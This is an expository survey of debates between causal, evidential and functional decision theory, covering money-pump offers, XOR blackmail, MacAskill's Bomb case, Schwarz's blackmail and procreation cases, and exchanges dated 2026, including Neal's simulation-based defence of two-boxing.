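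Soares and Levinstein argue that the lesion case is incomplete for an FDT agent. A lesion can't change the output of a fixed function, so it must work by sometimes overriding the agent's procedure. They suppose that this happens equally often in people with and without the lesion. When the agent's procedure is in control, the ordinary odds apply, so shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she shoots. Other ways of completing the story give other answers. Soares and Levinstein accept that agents who shoot may fare worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside the agent's control. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain missing out on the million in the same way, so this defence works only if the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's procedure in a way that the lesion doesn't.

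### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem gains less than she could have, but she doesn't lose any of her own money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which she does. In Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. The seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

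Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he pays $1 for an expected 75 cents and loses 25 cents on average. EDT and FDT agents therefore buy nothing. A CDT agent values the boxes using the probabilities he had before choosing. The seller can't have predicted that he would take both boxes, so at least one is full, and he must give at least one of them a 50% chance or better of being full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

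Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. She made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he regards that purchase as an outsider would, as a loss of 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. (Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.)

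The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal theorist might make that nobody could predict him so well. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about a cent per sale on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had won 61% more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee the result, but she could empty both boxes whenever she saw him toss one.

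Changing CDT is more promising. A buyer who follows the policy he would have chosen on Monday saves the 20 cents, but he still loses in the original one-step offer. A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst, buys nothing and can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the argument succeeds against orthodox CDT without forcing anyone to one-box.

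Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version he prefers, an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility by the agent's probabilities at the time of choice. If the buyer leans towards one box, the other looks better, and if he leans towards neither, both look better than buying nothing, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no option is stable, and Schwarz could then understand someone who said that no option was permissible and none was forbidden. This answer avoids endorsing the loss, but it gives the buyer no advice in a case where buying nothing is obviously safe.

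Schwarz finds a case by J. Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a fixed cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the third. Whether or not a CDT agent expects to swap, she thinks the next box is worth $100 more than the one she holds, so she swaps. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even. Schwarz answers, much as Lewis did about the million, that the two agents never faced equally good options, because the predictor gave the CDT agent a box with a debt in it and the EDT agent an empty one.

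### XOR blackmail

EDT has trouble with XOR blackmail, named after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In this case, an honest blackmailer writes to a homeowner only if she either has termites, which cost her $1,000,000, or will pay him $1,000, but not both.

Suppose the sender never makes a mistake and the homeowner has received his letter. If she pays, she can be sure that her house is sound and that she has lost only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure of losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because her output affects the conditions under which the letter comes but not whether she has termites.

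If 1% of houses have termites, a homeowner disposed to pay loses an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the blackmailer, while one disposed to refuse loses only the $10,000. Soares and Levinstein's formula subtracts the payment even when no letter comes, which exaggerates the difference but doesn't change the verdict. They prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't help the homeowner even if she knows her own desires perfectly well.

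Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also want better evidence against EDT than Newcomb's problem. They agree with Lewis that EDT is flawed, but point out that rival theories such as FDT give the same verdict as EDT in Newcomb's problem.

An EDT agent can defend paying by pointing out that, among people who open the letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. An FDT supporter can explain why paying is still a mistake by also counting the homeowners who got no letter. A causal theorist can object simply that paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the EDT agent herself would have committed to refusing before any letter came. Anyone who defends her payment must therefore accept that she will act against a plan she had good reason to make.

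### Bomb

FDT supporters need the same way of counting in a case where it is much harder to accept. In MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, while Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

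CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, even though the bomb is in front of her and she knows that she will die. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, and there is almost certainly no bomb. If she values her life at a billion dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁵, compared with $100 for taking Right. She would switch to Right only if she valued her life at more than $10²⁶.

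MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring her should take the option with the highest payoff. He regards this as a basic constraint on any decision theory, and thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

Guaranteed Payoffs is hard to deny when stated in general terms, but it has an unwelcome consequence in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, she is also certain of her situation, so the principle requires her to keep the $1,000. A driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert. Anyone who adopts the principle has to accept that outcome or find a reason for her to pay, such as gratitude, that changes the payoffs. Rejecting the principle means accepting that a rational person could knowingly burn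 to death to carry out a policy of saving $100.

FDT's defenders usually begin by pointing out that of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100. Demski, replying to MacAskill, argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. Taking Left is the best policy under the probabilities used to set up Bomb. Critics answer that the agent with the bomb in front of her isn't choosing for the others.

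MacAskill doubted that judging by the prior made sense even in everyday choices. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judging by her prior seems to favour avocado. Demski replied that the best policy under the prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. The objection therefore doesn't apply to UDT, which lets her choice depend on what she observes. Demski's reply doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy ignores what she sees.

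Another defender, a MIRI employee, attacked Guaranteed Payoffs with a lower-stakes case. A predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin in which she wins $2 or loses $1. If she wins, he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. She loses, and is free to back out. By MacAskill's principle she should, but people who would back out never collect their winnings, while people who would pay make an average of 50 cents per bet. This is counterfactual mugging framed as an ordinary bet, and it shows that the principle rules out some profitable arrangements as well as the horrible one.

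Another reply in the discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that the verdict depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made its one mistake, and under UDT she takes Right and pays the $100. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. The commenter thought that a version of MacAskill's argument does work, at least for UDT applied to human beings, which is why the cell has an asterisk.

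### Blackmail and procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a case of ordinary blackmail. An agent has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The agent is certain he will never be blackmailed again, so he gains nothing by appearing tough.

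When blackmailed, CDT and EDT agents pay. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The verdict depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay the $1. Refusing is the better policy only if he targets fewer than one refuser in a million. If he mistakenly targets 1% of refusers, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so an FDT agent would pay the $1 too.

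Schwarz prefers to get the benefits of refusing blackmail by changing what the agent cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence will cooperate. Schwarz thinks such agents would do well in a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

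In his other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has children.

Schwarz gives no figures, but we can suppose that never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 60 and a happy one 100. Let *q* be the probability that the agent wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having children. Having children is then worth 60, and not having them is worth (1 − *q*) × 100, so an FDT agent has them if *q* is above 40%. A CDT agent takes his own existence for granted, so he has no children and is happy.

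Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. This is true among people who exist, but in a family where everyone followed CDT, the first person to face the choice would have no descendants. An FDT supporter can point to this, but must then accept that a man should make himself miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened. There is also a gap in the usual argument that FDT is the best theory for an agent to have, because if only the son switched to CDT, his father's choice would stay the same and the son would be better off.

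### The exchanges of 2026

At the end of June 2026, a critic posted an essay arguing that FDT has no definite content and that its verdicts are absurd. For the second claim, the critic relied mainly on Bomb and added a new case. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes a person only if he predicts that she will cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. An FDT agent who values waking up highly enough will cut off her leg.

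The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but with a greater loss and a longer delay. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg can't appeal to the timing alone to justify the difference. She might say that she owes the driver something, but then her reason for paying isn't the one FDT gives.

The essay also rejected the claim that FDT agents get the most utility. CDT does best if we count what an agent causes, EDT if we count what her acts indicate, and FDT if we count what depends on her procedure. The payoffs are therefore not a neutral test, though this doesn't show that FDT's measure is the wrong one.

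A reply in early July, which also proposed p-FDT, treated the predictor in Bomb as another player in a game. Criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand $100 face a similar decision. Attacking a company that won't pay takes effort and attracts the police, so they first predict whether it will pay. They almost never attack a company known to refuse, but on rare occasions they misjudge one and it loses its data. On this view, the agent who takes Left and burns is like that company, losing in a rare case under a policy that wins in nearly all others. The reply also objected that weighing a horrible death against $100 pushes people towards the safe option out of fear.

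The comparison makes FDT's advice less bizarre, but the criminals want money and respond to incentives, whereas the predictor in MacAskill's Bomb case is dead and had no stated motive. Game theorists have also long disagreed about whether it is rational to carry out a commitment that no longer benefits the agent. The reply's author acknowledged this disagreement and doubted that the word "rational" could settle whether to judge the branch or the policy.

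Some FDT supporters instead answer Bomb by saying that the agent can't rule out being the simulation. The June essay stipulated that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. It added that a selfish simulation would have no reason to help the person outside. One reader objected that if the real agent can detect such a difference and reason from it, the simulation won't reliably predict her choice.

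In a paper published on 22 August 2026, Neal uses the possibility of being simulated to defend CDT. Neal begins with versions of Newcomb's problem that somebody could stage. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, not nearly perfect. She could examine participants, look at facts such as their age or grades, and use statistical patterns to predict their choices. After she has filled the boxes, the participants have plenty of time to think. Neal argues that in such a concrete setting they should clearly take both boxes.

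Neal argues, however, that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. A CDT agent who cares about what the real participant receives should therefore take one box, given the usual payoffs, if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, she may do best to choose at random.

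The same reasoning gives no single answer in Bomb if the simulation also sees a bomb, because expecting to make either choice supports making it. An agent who expects to take Left should conclude that she is almost certainly simulated, since a real agent like her would hardly ever see a bomb, so taking Left looks safe. An agent who expects to take Right should think she is as likely to be real as simulated, and pay the $100.

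Neal's argument for two-boxing counts against EDT more than against FDT. Soares and Levinstein consider a predictor who uses only eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on her procedure. She would presumably do the same if the predictor used age and grades, but she takes one box when the predictor simulates her. So she and Neal's CDT agent act alike in both kinds of Newcomb problem, but they differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where Neal sees no comparable reason to cooperate and recommends defecting.
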